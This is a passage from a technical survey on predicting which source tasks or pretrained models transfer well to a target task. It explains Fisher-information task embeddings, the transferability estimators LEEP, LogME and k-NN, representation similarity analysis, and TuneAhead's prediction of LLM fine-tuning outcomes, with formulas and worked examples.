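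Noise cannot explain all of these differences. The DROP score of 60.0 is an average over 20 runs with a standard deviation of 4.0, far above the baseline of 19.4 (standard deviation 11.8). As a source for SciTail, STS-B beats MNLI by 9.5 points, which is also a large difference for averages of 20 runs. The other two studies used three runs per pair, so differences of a point or two between their sources mean little.

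### What a task label can and cannot predict

Human-assigned task types are a poor but not useless guide to transfer gain. In the BERT experiment, question-answering and labelling targets gained most, on average, from sources of their own type in all three regimes. But task types are little help in choosing among sources of the same type, and they can't be used to predict whether a run will collapse or a baseline will be unusually low.

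Later experiments on larger models use different designs. Sachdeva and colleagues fine-tuned vision-language models on source tasks and tested them without a second round of training, while Siboni and Rostami trained on mixtures of source tasks. These results do not establish whether the surprising task pairs found with BERT and RoBERTa would recur in current models.

None of the three intermediate-task studies compared transfer gains with the reuse of mechanisms inside the model. Lin and colleagues left all of T5's components unchanged, but did not measure which ones the model uses with the source and target prompts. In the other two studies, source training could have strengthened components that the target task needs, or only made target training more stable. Distinguishing these explanations would require intervening on the same components in the base model, the source-trained model and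 the final model.

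## Fisher-information task embeddings

Vu and colleagues tested thousands of source-target pairs to learn which tasks helped which. A task embedding is a vector computed once for each task, so researchers can compare two tasks by the distance between their vectors, without training on one and then the other. *TASK2VEC* (Achille, Maji and colleagues, 2019) computed such vectors for 1,460 image classification tasks, which form more than two million source-target pairs. It based the vectors on Fisher information, which measures how sensitive a model's predictions are to each weight.

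### The Fisher information of a task

Let $p_w(y \mid x)$ be the probability that a model with weights $w$ assigns to label $y$ for input $x$. The Fisher information matrix is

$$F = \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim p_w(y \mid x)}\left[\nabla_w \log p_w(y \mid x)\, \nabla_w \log p_w(y \mid x)^\top\right]$$

The inputs $x$ come from the task's dataset, and $y$ is drawn at random from the model's own predictions. Each diagonal entry of $F$ is the average squared gradient for one weight. If the weights change by a small amount $\delta$, the predictions change by an amount roughly proportional to $\delta^\top F \delta$, so a small change to a weight with a large diagonal entry changes the predictions a lot.

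For a two-label classifier, each example's contribution to the Fisher includes the factor $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the predicted probability of the first label. The factor is 0.25 when the model is undecided and about 0.01 when it is 99% sure. Examples near the decision boundary therefore dominate the Fisher, and all its entries are small if the model is confident on the whole task. Achille and colleagues confirmed on real tasks that the overall size of a task's vector correlates with the test error.

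### How Task2Vec computes a vector

1. Use the same network for every task. Achille and colleagues call it the probe network and use ResNet-34, pretrained on ImageNet. Fishers from different networks are not comparable, because their entries refer to different weights.
2. Replace the network's output layer, called the head, with a new one for the task's labels, and train only the head for two epochs.
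3. Estimate the diagonal of the Fisher for all the weights below the head. Ignoring the rest of the matrix amounts to assuming that interactions between filters don't matter. (A filter is a group of weights that detects one visual pattern.)
4. Average the entries within each filter. The result has one number per filter, so it has the same length whether the task has two labels or two hundred.

Direct estimates of the Fisher are noisy when the task has few examples, so Achille and colleagues carry out the third step indirectly. They add random noise to the weights and train the amount of noise in each filter, rewarding large amounts and penalising damage to the predictions. The head goes on training at the same time. If $\Lambda$ is the inverse variance of the noise, the best choice approximately satisfies

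$$\frac{\beta}{2N}\Lambda = F + \frac{\beta\lambda^2}{2N} I$$

where $N$ is the number of examples, $\lambda^2$ is a default value for the inverse variance, and $\beta$ sets how strongly the default counts. Filters that tolerate little noise have a high Fisher. If the task is trivial or has too few examples, only the default remains, and Achille and colleagues call the resulting vector the trivial embedding.

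### Distances between tasks

The symmetric distance between tasks $a$ and $b$ is

$$d_{\text{sym}}(F_a, F_b) = 1 - \cos\left(\frac{F_a}{F_a + F_b},\; \frac{F_b}{F_a + F_b}\right)$$

where $F_a$ and $F_b$ are now the tasks' vectors, and the division is entry by entry. Suppose a probe network has three filters, and three tasks have the Fisher diagonals $(4,1,1)$, $(8,2,2)$ and $(1,1,4)$. For the first two tasks, the normalised vectors are $(\tfrac13,\tfrac13,\tfrac13)$ and $(\tfrac23,\tfrac23,\tfrac23)$, which point the same way, so the distance is 0. For the first and third tasks, they are $(0.8, 0.5, 0.2)$ and $(0.2, 0.5, 0.8)$. The cosine is $0.57/0.93 \approx 0.61$, and the distance is about 0.39.

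With the normalisation, the distance depends only on the ratio between the two tasks' entries for each filter. Multiplying the first entry of all three vectors by 100 would leave every distance unchanged, which is useful because filters differ greatly in scale. But a filter that hardly affects either task then counts as much as one that is vital to both.

Achille and colleagues expected transfer to depend on the complexity of the source as well as on similarity, since pretraining on a broad, hard task often works better than pretraining on a close but simple one. They therefore subtract a correction:

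$$d_{\text{asym}}(a \to b) = d_{\text{sym}}(F_a, F_b) - \alpha\, d_{\text{sym}}(F_a, F_0)$$

$F_0$ is the trivial embedding, and $\alpha = 0.15$ worked best with their probe network. The correction does not always increase with the size of the vector. If $F_0$ is $(1,1,1)$ in the example, its distance is 0.16 from $(4,1,1)$ but only 0.13 from $(8,2,2)$. The second task therefore gets a smaller correction, although its larger vector should mean that it is harder.

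### Testing Task2Vec as a selector

Achille and colleagues first compared the symmetric distance with the taxonomic tree, using tasks that involve telling species apart within one group, such as rodents. The distance followed the tree fairly closely. Clothing tasks that used the same images with different labels also formed sensible groups, with "jeans" close to "denim" and "ripped". The probe network's average activations, which don't depend on the labels, could not separate the clothing tasks.

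They then used the vectors to choose among networks called experts. Each expert was a ResNet-34 pretrained on ImageNet and fine-tuned on one task or a group of related tasks. For each new task, they froze every expert and trained a linear classifier on its features. The table shows how much higher the error was, on average, than with the best available expert.

| How the expert was chosen | Species tasks | Mixed tasks |
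|---|---|---|
| At random | +59.5% | +112.5% |
| Always plain ImageNet | +30.2% | +75.7% |
| Symmetric distance | +42.5% | +40.3% |
| Asymmetric distance | +10.0% | +29.2% |

On species tasks, selecting experts by the distance that reproduced the taxonomy gave worse results than always using the ImageNet expert. Achille and colleagues suggest that an expert trained on a very similar task may be too simple to transfer well. Another variant, which also learns a correction for each expert from its known results, reduced the excess error to 6.8% and 27.8%.

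Since the experts were frozen, the new classifier had to reuse their features, as in Taskonomy. Achille and colleagues also let the experts' weights change on four tasks, and the chosen experts still beat the plain ImageNet model. Both experiments measured only error.

### TextEmb and TaskEmb

Vu and colleagues adapted the idea to BERT in two ways. TextEmb is the average text representation and needs no labels. It worked for question answering but poorly for classification. TaskEmb uses the Fisher information. They fine-tune BERT on the task, then average the squared gradients of the log-probability of the correct answers over the training set. They do this separately for several parts of BERT, such as the attention layers and the word embeddings, and rank the source tasks by cosine similarity for each part. To combine the rankings, they give a source in position $r$ the score $1/(60+r)$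 in each ranking and add up the scores.

The table shows the average position, out of 32, that each method gave to the source with the largest measured gain. Lower is better, and a random order would average 16.5.

| Targets | Dataset size | TextEmb | TaskEmb |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classification and regression, full data | 8.5 | 13.1 | 6.2 |
| Question answering, full data | 13.8 | 6.8 | 6.5 |
| Sequence labelling, full data | 19.2 | 10.4 | 9.6 |
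| Classification and regression, 1,000 target examples | 9.8 | 8.6 | 8.2 |
| Question answering, 1,000 target examples | 13.6 | 4.1 | 4.0 |
| Sequence labelling, 1,000 target examples | 20.3 | 8.5 | 4.4 |

TaskEmb is best in every row, but for question answering it barely improves on TextEmb, so the gradients add little information beyond the text. The dataset-size baseline does better when sources are limited to the target's own task type. For question answering, it then ties with TaskEmb on full data (3.2 each, out of 10) and is slightly ahead with 1,000 target examples (2.3 against 2.5). Neither embedding predicted the surprising results, such as the usefulness of STS-B as a source for other sentence tasks and of labelling tasks for DROP.

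Later comparisons were less favourable to Fisher embeddings. *What to Pre-Train on?* (2021) compared ways of choosing source tasks for RoBERTa and found that sentence-encoder embeddings ranked sources best among the feature embeddings, even with only ten target examples. A version of TaskEmb computed after a few training steps ranked sources better than the models' accuracy after the same steps, but accuracy did better as the number of steps increased.

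Sileo and Moens (2021), in *Analysis and Prediction of NLP models via Task Embeddings*, used several embeddings to predict properties of 101 language tasks, such as their type and subject matter. The Fisher embeddings averaged 44.5% accuracy, compared with 66.2% for TextEmb and 39.8% for always guessing the most common answer. Sileo and Moens attribute the Fisher embeddings' low accuracy to each one coming from a separately fine-tuned network, so that they do not lie in a comparable space. Vu and colleagues acknowledged this problem but found that, when data was limited, embeddings from fine-tuned models predicted transfer better than those from a frozen model.

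### Recycling the optimiser's squared gradients

Computing the Fisher requires an extra pass over the data with a separate gradient for each example. Li, Dangel and colleagues (2025), in *Fishers for Free?*, point out that Adam, the most common optimiser for neural networks, already stores something similar. For each weight, it keeps a running average of the squared gradient:

$$v \leftarrow \alpha v + (1-\alpha)\left(\frac{1}{B}\sum_{n=1}^{B} g_n\right)^2$$

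where $g_n$ is the gradient for example $n$ in a batch of $B$. Here $\alpha$ is Adam's own constant, usually 0.999, so the average reaches back over roughly a thousand training steps and includes gradients from older versions of the weights.

Adam also averages the gradients before squaring them, while the Fisher averages their squares. If two examples have gradients of 3 and −3, the average of the squares is 9 and the square of the average is 0. Such differences would even out, apart from a constant factor, if the labels were drawn at random from the model's predictions, but they may not with the dataset's real labels.

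Li and colleagues fine-tuned BERT on 22 of Vu and colleagues' datasets and used the stored averages as task embeddings. Computing the ordinary Fisher took over 14 hours in total, while loading the stored averages took less than a tenth of a second. The table again gives the average position of the best source.

| Targets and candidate sources | Dataset size | Fisher | Recycled | Random order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
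| Classification and regression, 10 of the same type | 4.8 | 4.6 | 3.8 | 5.5 |
| Classification and regression, all 21 | 11.6 | 9.0 | 6.7 | 11.0 |
| Question answering, 10 of the same type | 7.4 | 5.3 | 4.5 | 5.5 |
| Question answering, all 21 | 10.8 | 8.0 | 5.8 | 11.0 |

The recycled version beats the ordinary Fisher in every row, but not on every measure. The ordinary Fisher had the higher mean reciprocal rank, which gives most credit for putting the best source first or second, when all 21 sources competed (0.312 against 0.261, and 0.350 against 0.301). Li and colleagues note that the rankings are noisy because many sources produce similar results, and they do not claim that either version is better. Among sources of the same type, the ordinary Fisher is barely better than a random order in these results, so matching it there means little.

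The shortcut also needs the optimiser's stored values, which developers rarely publish with their models. In a separate experiment on merging models, these values worked less well when Li and colleagues stopped training early.

### What changes the Fisher besides the task

A task's vector depends on the probe network. When Achille and colleagues replaced ResNet with VGG-13, the excess error on species tasks rose from 10.0% to 38.0%. The probe's training data may matter too. On Tox21, a set of 12 molecular toxicity tests, *Information-Theoretic Requirements for Gradient-Based Task Affinity Estimation in Multi-Task Learning* (2026) reports a correlation of only 0.03 between Task2Vec similarity and measured task relationships, although the comparison used Task2Vec without adapting it to molecules.

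The amount of head training affects the embedding because the gradient reaches the lower layers through the head. If the head's weights were all zero, every filter's Fisher information would be zero. Training the head for a long time makes its predictions confident, which shrinks the factor $p(1-p)$. Achille and colleagues reduce this problem by training every head on the same number of images per epoch, regardless of dataset size.

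Vu et al. and Li et al. both use the empirical Fisher, which replaces the random draws of $y$ with the dataset's labels. With two labels, this changes the factor $p(1-p)$ to $(y-p)^2$, where $y$ is 1 for the first label and 0 for the second. Suppose the model is 99% sure of the first label. The true Fisher's factor is about 0.01 whatever the dataset's label is. The empirical factor is 0.0001 if the label agrees with the model and 0.98 if it doesn't, so one mislabelled example can outweigh nearly ten thousand correct ones.

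For large language models, researchers often compute the Fisher only for small LoRA matrices. *Learning to Extrapolate to New Tasks* (2026) does this for GPT2-Large and uses only layers 10 to 32, arguing that gradients from layers that handle the input's form would outweigh the rest. Without normalisation, a single layer can also dominate the distance between embeddings. *Collaborative and Efficient Fine-tuning* (2026) points out that different pairs of LoRA matrices can produce the same update. For example, doubling $B$ and halving $A$ leaves $BA$ unchanged, but multiplies the Fisher of $A$ by four and divides that of $B$ by four.

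### Labels, signs and answer words

Fisher information uses squared gradients, so it loses their sign. If one task pushes a weight up with a gradient of −2 and another pushes it down with a gradient of 2, both have a Fisher of 4 for that weight. A task and a copy with its two labels swapped can therefore have similar embeddings. In Task2Vec the embeddings are identical, because the head trained on the swapped labels is the original head with its two outputs swapped.

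This is a serious flaw in a score meant to predict forgetting or transfer gain in a language model. The model keeps its output layer, so training it to label good reviews as bad would make it worse at classifying them correctly. The flaw may be harmless for predicting reuse, because the model could recognise good reviews with the same attention heads and reverse only the last step.

The opposite problem can arise in the output layer. Sweeney (2026), in *The Geometry of Updates*, compares tasks by the cosine similarity of their full Fisher matrices for that layer. If $a$ is the activation entering the layer and $e$ is the error in its outputs, the inner product of two tasks' matrices is

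$$\langle F_i, F_j \rangle = \mathbb{E}\left[(a^\top a')^2 (e^\top e')^2\right]$$

with $(a, e)$ from one task and $(a', e')$ from the other. Two tasks can have the same activations and still score zero if their errors fall on different output words. In a test on Llama-3.1-8B, another Meta language model, only the answer words varied between tasks. An estimate of this similarity picked the best source 66.7% of the time, compared with 20%, the rate for random choice, when Sweeney used activations alone. The measure is informative about transfer, but two tasks that use the same heads could score low simply because one answers "yes" or "no" and the other "true" or "false".

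### Sensitive weights and reused mechanisms

A weight has high Fisher information for a task if a small change to it would affect the task. Some researchers use this as evidence of which parts of a network tasks share. *Learning Non-linguistic Skills without Sacrificing Linguistic Proficiency* (2023) compares Fisher values for arithmetic and language tasks, and attributes the loss of language ability after arithmetic training to the parameters they share. *Can Spectral-Clipping Enable Better Learning While Forgetting Less for Low-Rank Adaptation?* (2026) scales two tasks' Fisher matrices to the same total and measures their overlap, from 0 for entirely different weights to 1 for proportional matrices. It then splits RoBERTa's pretrained weight matrices into parts by singular value. The overlap between pretraining text and each language task is lower in the parts with smaller singular values,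 which the paper interprets as a sign that fine-tuning has difficulty reusing those parts.

That interpretation treats sensitivity as use, but a network can depend heavily on a component even when small changes to its weights barely affect the predictions. In Achille and colleagues' formula for a small two-layer network, the Fisher of a unit with activation $z$ contains the factor $z^2(1-z)^2$, which is 0.0625 at $z = 0.5$ and about 0.0001 at $z = 0.99$. The unit at 0.99 therefore looks over 600 times less important, although switching it off would remove nearly twice as much activation. An attention head that always puts nearly all its weight on the right word could have a low Fisher for the same reason.

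Li and colleagues did intervene on weights in another experiment. In fine-tuned BERT-Large models, they reset all weights to their pretrained values except those with the highest Fisher information. The paper gives the share of weights kept as 50% in one place and 0.50% in another. The models averaged 82.4 on a set of language benchmarks, against 73.2 when the weights to keep were chosen at random. Fisher information therefore helps find the changes that a fine-tuned model needs, but the experiment did not test whether those changes adjust an old mechanism or build a new one.

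None of the experiments on Fisher embeddings intervened on model components. Achille and colleagues compared the embeddings with taxonomy and classification error, Vu and colleagues and Li and colleagues with transfer gain, and Sileo and Moens with task properties. Fisher measures can also group tasks that seem related but don't transfer well. *Unifying Detection and Adaptation in Task-Free Continual Learning* (2026) found that a Fisher measure based on 32 examples per task grouped the entailment tasks MNLI, CB and RTE together in T5-base, but when Lin and colleagues used MNLI as a source task for RTE on the same model, it slightly harmed performance.

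LLaMA-7B would allow a direct test, because Prakash and colleagues have already identified 72 heads that track boxes. A researcher could compute each head's Fisher information on the box prompts and check whether those 72 rank near the top. The researcher could then do the same on arithmetic prompts and check whether the heads that rank high on both tasks are the ones whose removal damages both.

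## Transferability estimators and representation similarity

Fisher embeddings require gradients and, in Vu and colleagues' version, a separately fine-tuned model for every task. Transferability estimators only need to run the pretrained model forwards. They score how well the features it already has fit the target task. Researchers developed most of these estimators for image classification, and they nearly all follow the same steps:

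1. Pass the labelled target examples through a pretrained model with its weights frozen, and store either its last-layer features or its output probabilities.
2. Calculate one number for how well the stored values fit the target labels.
3. Repeat with every candidate model and rank the models by that number.

To test an estimator, researchers fine-tune all the candidates and compare the estimated ranking with the ranking by measured accuracy. The usual measure of agreement is weighted Kendall's tau, which penalizes mistakes near the top of the ranking more heavily.

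### LEEP

LEEP, short for log expected empirical prediction, uses the output layer that the model had before fine-tuning. Suppose a network sorts images into source classes $z$, and $\theta(x)_z$ is the probability it gives to class $z$ for input $x$. LEEP first estimates how often each target label $y$ goes with each source class over the $n$ target examples:

$$\hat P(y, z) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i:\, y_i = y} \theta(x_i)_z, \qquad \hat P(y \mid z) = \frac{\hat P(y, z)}{\sum_{y'} \hat P(y', z)}$$

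It then predicts each target label by way of the source classes, and averages the log-probabilities of the correct labels:

$$\mathrm{LEEP} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log \sum_z \hat P(y_i \mid z)\,\theta(x_i)_z$$

For example, suppose a source model with two classes outputs (0.9, 0.1), (0.8, 0.2), (0.2, 0.8) and (0.1, 0.9) on four target examples with labels 1, 1, 0 and 0. The probabilities of the first source class sum to 1.7 over the examples with label 1 and to 0.3 over those with label 0. So $\hat P(1 \mid \text{first class}) = 1.7/2 = 0.85$, and by symmetry $\hat P(0 \mid \text{second class}) = 0.85$.

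The predicted probability of the correct label is $0.85 \times 0.9 + 0.15 \times 0.1 = 0.78$ for the first example and $0.85 \times 0.8 + 0.15 \times 0.2 = 0.71$ for the second. By symmetry, the other two examples have the same two probabilities, so the LEEP score is the average of $\ln 0.78$ and $\ln 0.71$, about −0.30.

The highest possible score is 0, reached when the model's outputs are certain and match the labels perfectly. If the labels were 1, 0, 0 and 1 instead, the source classes would carry no information about them, so every prediction would be 0.5 and the score would be $\ln 0.5 \approx -0.69$. Reversing all the original labels leaves the score at −0.30, because LEEP estimates the match between source classes and target labels from the data.

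LEEP can't score a model that has no classes, such as one that learned from unlabelled images. A variant called N-LEEP avoids this by clustering the target features and using the clusters in place of source classes.

### LogME

LogME, the logarithm of maximum evidence, ignores the old output layer and asks how well a linear model could predict the labels from the features. Let $F$ be the table of features, with a row per target example, and let $y$ be a column with 1 for the examples in one class and 0 for the rest. The assumed model is

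$$y = Fw + \varepsilon, \qquad w \sim \mathcal N(0, \alpha^{-1} I), \qquad \varepsilon \sim \mathcal N(0, \beta^{-1} I)$$

where $w$ holds the linear model's weights and $\varepsilon$ is noise. The score for the class is

$$\mathrm{LogME} = \max_{\alpha, \beta}\; \frac{1}{n} \log \int p(y \mid F, w, \beta)\, p(w \mid \alpha)\, dw$$

and the final score is the average over classes. The integral matters when there are more features than examples. Some setting of $w$ can then fit almost any labels perfectly, so the quality of the best fit reveals nothing about the features. LogME averages over all settings of $w$, weighted by how plausible they are, and so favours features that predict the labels without finely tuned weights.

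LogME scores are not comparable between tasks with different numbers of classes. If the features are useless, the best linear model predicts roughly 0 for every example, and with $K$ equally common classes the score is about $\tfrac12 \ln K - \tfrac12 \ln 2\pi - \tfrac12$. This is −0.27 for 10 classes and 0.88 for 100. The score rises with the number of classes even though accuracy usually falls.

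### Nearest-neighbour accuracy

The simplest estimator classifies each example by looking at similar ones. Sorkhei, Matsoukas and colleagues (2025), in *k-NN as a Simple and Effective Estimator of Transferability*, split the target's training set into a reference part $A$ with 80% of the examples and a test part $B$ with 20%. For each example in $B$ they found the $k = 200$ examples in $A$ whose features had the highest cosine similarity to its own, and predicted its label from theirs. The score is the accuracy of these predictions:

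$$\text{k-NN} = \frac{1}{|B|} \sum_{x \in B} \mathbf 1\left[\hat y_k(x) = y(x)\right]$$

k-NN requires no training, and Sorkhei and colleagues found that the choice of $k$ made little difference. If we treat the four outputs in the LEEP example as features, every example has the same label as its nearest neighbour, so k-NN accuracy with $k=1$ is 100%. This accuracy doesn't measure how clearly the two groups are separated, which LEEP partly does.

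### Predicting accuracy and predicting gain

Sorkhei and colleagues tested k-NN against 23 existing measures in over 42,000 experiments on 16 image datasets, 4 as sources and 12 as targets. They used 11 network architectures. They measured final accuracy and gain separately, with gain defined as

$$\frac{\mathrm{perf}(P) - \mathrm{perf}(RI)}{\mathrm{perf}(P)}$$

where $P$ is the pretrained network and $RI$ the same network trained from random weights. To turn an estimator into a predictor of gain, they also applied it to the untrained network and put the two scores into the same formula.

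The table gives average weighted taus. In the first two columns of numbers, a network pretrained on one source transfers to 12 targets. In the last two, 11 architectures pretrained on ImageNet are compared on each target, and the taus are averaged over the 12 targets. GBC measures how much the target classes overlap in feature space, and PACTran uses a theoretical bound on how well the model will generalise.

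| Score | Targets vary, accuracy | Targets vary, gain | Models vary, accuracy | Models vary, gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| k-NN | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.49 |
| GBC | 0.67 | 0.69 | 0.49 | 0.01 |
| LEEP | 0.64 | 0.55 | 0.26 | −0.26 |
| PACTran | 0.58 | 0.74 | 0.12 | 0.01 |
| LogME | −0.47 | −0.13 | 0.37 | 0.11 |
| Distance between source and target images | −0.30 | 0.70 | – | – |
| Fewer target classes | 0.55 | −0.63 | – | – |

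The number of classes in the target task predicts final accuracy about as well as several of the estimators do, even though it uses no information about the network. Much of the estimators' apparent success in the first column must therefore reflect how easy the tasks are. Tasks with more classes gained more from pretraining, so the class count correlates positively with gain but negatively with final accuracy. In a third experiment, Sorkhei and colleagues varied only the number of classes, by removing some from the target task. LEEP and k-NN both had a correlation of 0.98 with final accuracy, and the class count predicted it equally well.

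LogME's negative values in the first two columns are consistent with its bias towards tasks with many classes. When Sorkhei and colleagues kept the same 345 classes and changed only the style of the images, such as from photographs to sketches, LogME's correlation with accuracy rose to 0.63. The correlation for GBC, the best predictor of accuracy in the first column, fell to 0.36.

k-NN was the only one of the 24 scores without a negative correlation in any individual test. Its 0.90 for gain is impressive, but the formula for gain suits k-NN better than its rivals, because k-NN accuracy and final accuracy are on the same scale. LEEP scores are always negative. If LEEP is −0.30 for the pretrained network and −0.69 for the untrained one, the formula gives $(-0.30 + 0.69)/(-0.30) = -1.3$, and a better pretrained network would make the result even lower. Some of the low values for gain may reflect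 this arithmetic.

The last two columns are the relevant ones for choosing a model. There, k-NN's correlation with gain averages 0.49 but ranges from 0.04 on Caltech-101 to 0.87 on Caltech-256, two similar collections of object photographs. With only 11 models per target, the correlation on one dataset is a weak guide to the correlation on another.

### Changing the source data or the fine-tuning method

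Kazemi, Rezvani and Baktashmotlagh (2025), in *Benchmarking Transferability*, tested whether the estimators work on models that were not pretrained on ImageNet. They compared 11 architectures, each pretrained separately on ImageNet and on four smaller image datasets. ETran combines a measure of class separation with a check on whether the target images resemble the model's training data. Its average weighted tau was 0.562 for the ImageNet models and 0.143 for those pretrained on CIFAR-100, a set of tiny images. LogME's fell from 0.534 to 0.261. But SFDA, which also scores class separation, did slightly better on models pretrained on flower photographs (0.514) than on the ImageNet models (0.501).

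Kazemi and colleagues propose a score that needs no target labels. The model labels the target images with its own source classes, trains on those labels for two epochs, and scores higher the less its weights change. Because the score ignores target labels, it is the same for any two tasks on the same images. It also compares only the overall distribution of weight values before and after training, so it would miss two weights swapping values. On average, it predicted accuracy slightly better than the alternatives when only the output layer was trained (0.387, against 0.374 for SFDA), and better than ETran, SFDA and LogME on the supervised CIFAR-100 models. It did worst of the four on the ImageNet models, where the ranking came from full fine-tuning.

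The fine-tuning method matters too. In *Feature Space Perturbation*, Khoba, Wang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned 11 ImageNet architectures on 11 targets in three ways: changing all the weights, only the last block and output layer, or only the output layer. The table shows each estimator's average weighted tau. NCTI measures how close the features are to the tight, separate clusters that long training tends to produce.

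| Estimator | All weights | Last block and output layer | Output layer only |
|---|---|---|---|
| N-LEEP | 0.57 | 0.42 | 0.62 |
| LogME | 0.54 | 0.51 | 0.28 |
| GBC | 0.51 | 0.47 | 0.27 |
| SFDA | 0.66 | 0.45 | 0.47 |
| NCTI | 0.70 | 0.54 | 0.61 |

Khoba and colleagues report that the average fell from 0.59 when all weights were trained to 0.47 when only the last block was. More surprisingly, the last column shows that LogME made its worst predictions when only the output layer was trained. Training only that layer fits a linear classifier to frozen features, which is close to what LogME simulates. If LogME predicted full fine-tuning well because it measures how useful the frozen features are, it should have done at least as well when the features stayed frozen. Its correlation with full fine-tuning may instead come from another difference between the architectures, such as size.

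Kazemi and colleagues measured LogME at 0.50 on a nearly identical set of ImageNet models after training the output layer for only two epochs, so this result depends on the training details.

Khoba and colleagues improved all five estimators for full fine-tuning by making the classes harder to separate before scoring the features. They pushed each example away from the centre of its class and moved the classes closer together. Models whose features still separated the classes ranked higher, and LogME's average rose from 0.54 to 0.70. For output-layer training, the change clearly helped only three of the five estimators.

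### Comparing two task networks

Representation similarity analysis compares a target task with a source task by comparing networks that have learned them. It comes from neuroscience, where researchers use it to compare brain responses with computational models. Dwivedi and Roig (2019), in *Representation Similarity Analysis for Efficient Task taxonomy & Transfer Learning*, applied it to 20 of the pretrained Taskonomy networks. For each pair of networks, they took these steps:

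1. Pass the same 500 images through both networks and store each image's activations at a chosen layer.
2. For each network, calculate $1 - \rho$ for every pair of images, where $\rho$ is the Pearson correlation between their activations. This gives a table of 124,750 dissimilarities.
3. Compare the two tables by Spearman's rank correlation,

$$r_s = 1 - \frac{6 \sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2 - 1)}$$

where $n$ is the number of image pairs and $d_i$ is the difference between the ranks of pair $i$ in the two tables.

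With three images, for example, one network might give dissimilarities of 0.2, 0.9 and 0.7 for the three pairs, and the other 0.1, 0.5 and 0.6. The ranks are 1, 3, 2 and 1, 2, 3, so $r_s = 1 - 6 \cdot 2 / (3 \cdot 8) = 0.5$. The two networks agree on which pair of images is most alike but not on which is least alike. Like CKA, the method can compare networks with different numbers of neurons.

Dwivedi and Roig compared these similarities with Taskonomy's measured transfer results for 17 tasks. The average Spearman correlation was 0.76. The most similar source task was the best measured source for 7 of the 17 targets, in the top three for 14 and in the top five for 16. A random choice among the other 16 tasks would be in the top five for about 5 targets.

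The measured transfers used frozen encoders, so Dwivedi and Roig also tested the method when all the weights can change, by fine-tuning networks to label every pixel in Pascal VOC images with an object class. Starting from networks trained on object classes, scene classes, occlusion edges and Taskonomy's own version of pixel labelling gave scores between 0.649 and 0.653. Random weights gave 0.608, and the two sources with low similarity gave 0.590 and 0.589, so the method separated good sources from harmful ones. Dwivedi and Roig were surprised that the pixel-labelling network was not the best source for another pixel-labelling task, but the four good sources differ by at most 0.004, which may be noise.

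The method requires a network trained on the target task, though a small one seems to be enough. Networks with a handful of layers, trained on images from a single building, gave source rankings similar to those from the full Taskonomy networks (average Spearman correlation 0.85). The similarity is symmetric, so it gives the same score for transfer in either direction. Dwivedi and Roig reply that only the order of sources for a given target matters, but a symmetric score can get that order wrong too.

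The choice of layer made a large difference to the similarities. In the first block, they were high for nearly all pairs of tasks. They fell with depth, and the tasks formed clear two-dimensional, three-dimensional and semantic groups only near the end of the encoder. Two tasks can therefore have low similarity at the end of the encoder even if their early layers are nearly identical. High similarity in early layers is not strong evidence of shared mechanisms either, since two networks with the same architecture may represent images similarly because they receive the same pixels.

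### Predicting fine-tuning results for language models

Estimators like LEEP and k-NN need a fixed list of labels, which much language-model fine-tuning lacks. In *TuneAhead*, Luo, Long and colleagues (2026) instead learned to predict results from past runs. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open chat model, with LoRA more than 1,300 times, varying the dataset and training settings. They measured each fine-tuned model's accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge in many subjects.

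TuneAhead computes 24 features for each run. Fourteen describe the dataset, including its size, its share of near-duplicates and how hard its text is for a language model to predict. The other ten come from a trial run of 100 training steps and include the slope and variance of the loss, the size of the gradients and how far the weights move. A set of decision trees then learns to predict accuracy from these features.

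| Predictor | Typical error (points) | Predictions within 3 points |
|---|---|---|
| Extrapolation from the trial run | 7.43 | 32.8% |
| Base model's perplexity on the data | 6.58 | 32.8% |
| Dataset features only | 3.50 | 49.3% |
| Trial-run features only | 3.38 | 55.6% |
| Results from smaller models (ProxyLM) | 2.11 | 85.8% |
| TuneAhead | 1.47 | 95.1% |

These results come from 370 runs that Luo and colleagues held out of the predictor's training, and "typical error" means root mean squared error. The base model's perplexity, which rises with its loss on the data, still explained 85% of the variance. Errors of several points are compatible with such a high figure because the outcomes varied so widely. The fine-tuned model ended below 50% accuracy in 56% of the held-out runs and above 70% in only 2.9%. One run ended at 20.2%, below the 25% expected from random guessing with four answer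 options.

TuneAhead therefore mainly detects runs that damage the model. Its most influential features were the stability of the loss and a measure of how sensitive the loss is to small weight changes, followed by the shares of outliers and near-duplicates in the data. These features describe data and training quality, not how related the new task is to what the model could already do. MMLU is also a general test, not the task in the fine-tuning data, so the predicted outcome is closer to forgetting than to success on the target task.

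The predictor doesn't carry over to other models unchanged. Luo and colleagues trained one predictor on 400 runs of Llama-3-8B, with an error of 5.02 points, and another on 450 runs of the much smaller Qwen2-0.5B, with an error of 3.75 points. They tested only LoRA with a modest range of settings, and warn that 100 steps may not be the right length for a trial run elsewhere.

Three of them also developed a theory of how long such a trial should be. Luo, Wang and Tang (2026), in *A Risk Decomposition Framework for Pre-Hoc Fine-Tuning Prediction*, treat the result $R$ as random, since it depends on things like the order of the data. Let $\mathcal I_c$ be what is known after $c$ steps and $\mathcal I_\infty$ what is known after the whole run. The smallest possible expected squared error is

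$$\mathcal L(c) = \mathbb E\left[\mathrm{Var}(R \mid \mathcal I_\infty)\right] + \mathbb E\left[\mathrm{Var}(R \mid \mathcal I_c) - \mathrm{Var}(R \mid \mathcal I_\infty)\right]$$

No trial run can reduce the first term, which they call the intrinsic limit and attribute partly to a mismatch between data and model. But anyone who had seen the whole run, including the final weights, would know the result almost exactly. The intrinsic limit can therefore only be large if the record of the run leaves something out, for instance by including the losses but not the weights.

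The second term shrinks as the trial run gets longer. Under regularity conditions on late training, they argue that it can't shrink faster than $Kc^{-\alpha}$, where $K$ and $\alpha$ depend on the task and the optimiser. If it follows that curve exactly and each step has cost $\lambda$, which a factor $\gamma$ converts into units of error, the best length is

$$c^\star = \left(\frac{\alpha K}{\gamma \lambda}\right)^{\frac{1}{\alpha + 1}}$$

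With the invented values $K = 100$, $\alpha = 1$ and $\gamma\lambda = 0.01$, this gives 100 steps, and quadrupling $K$ would give 200. Dataset features and a short trial are enough when uncertainty falls quickly, but a longer trial is needed when it falls slowly. This supports the warning that 100 steps may not suit every task.

### Features that would suffice

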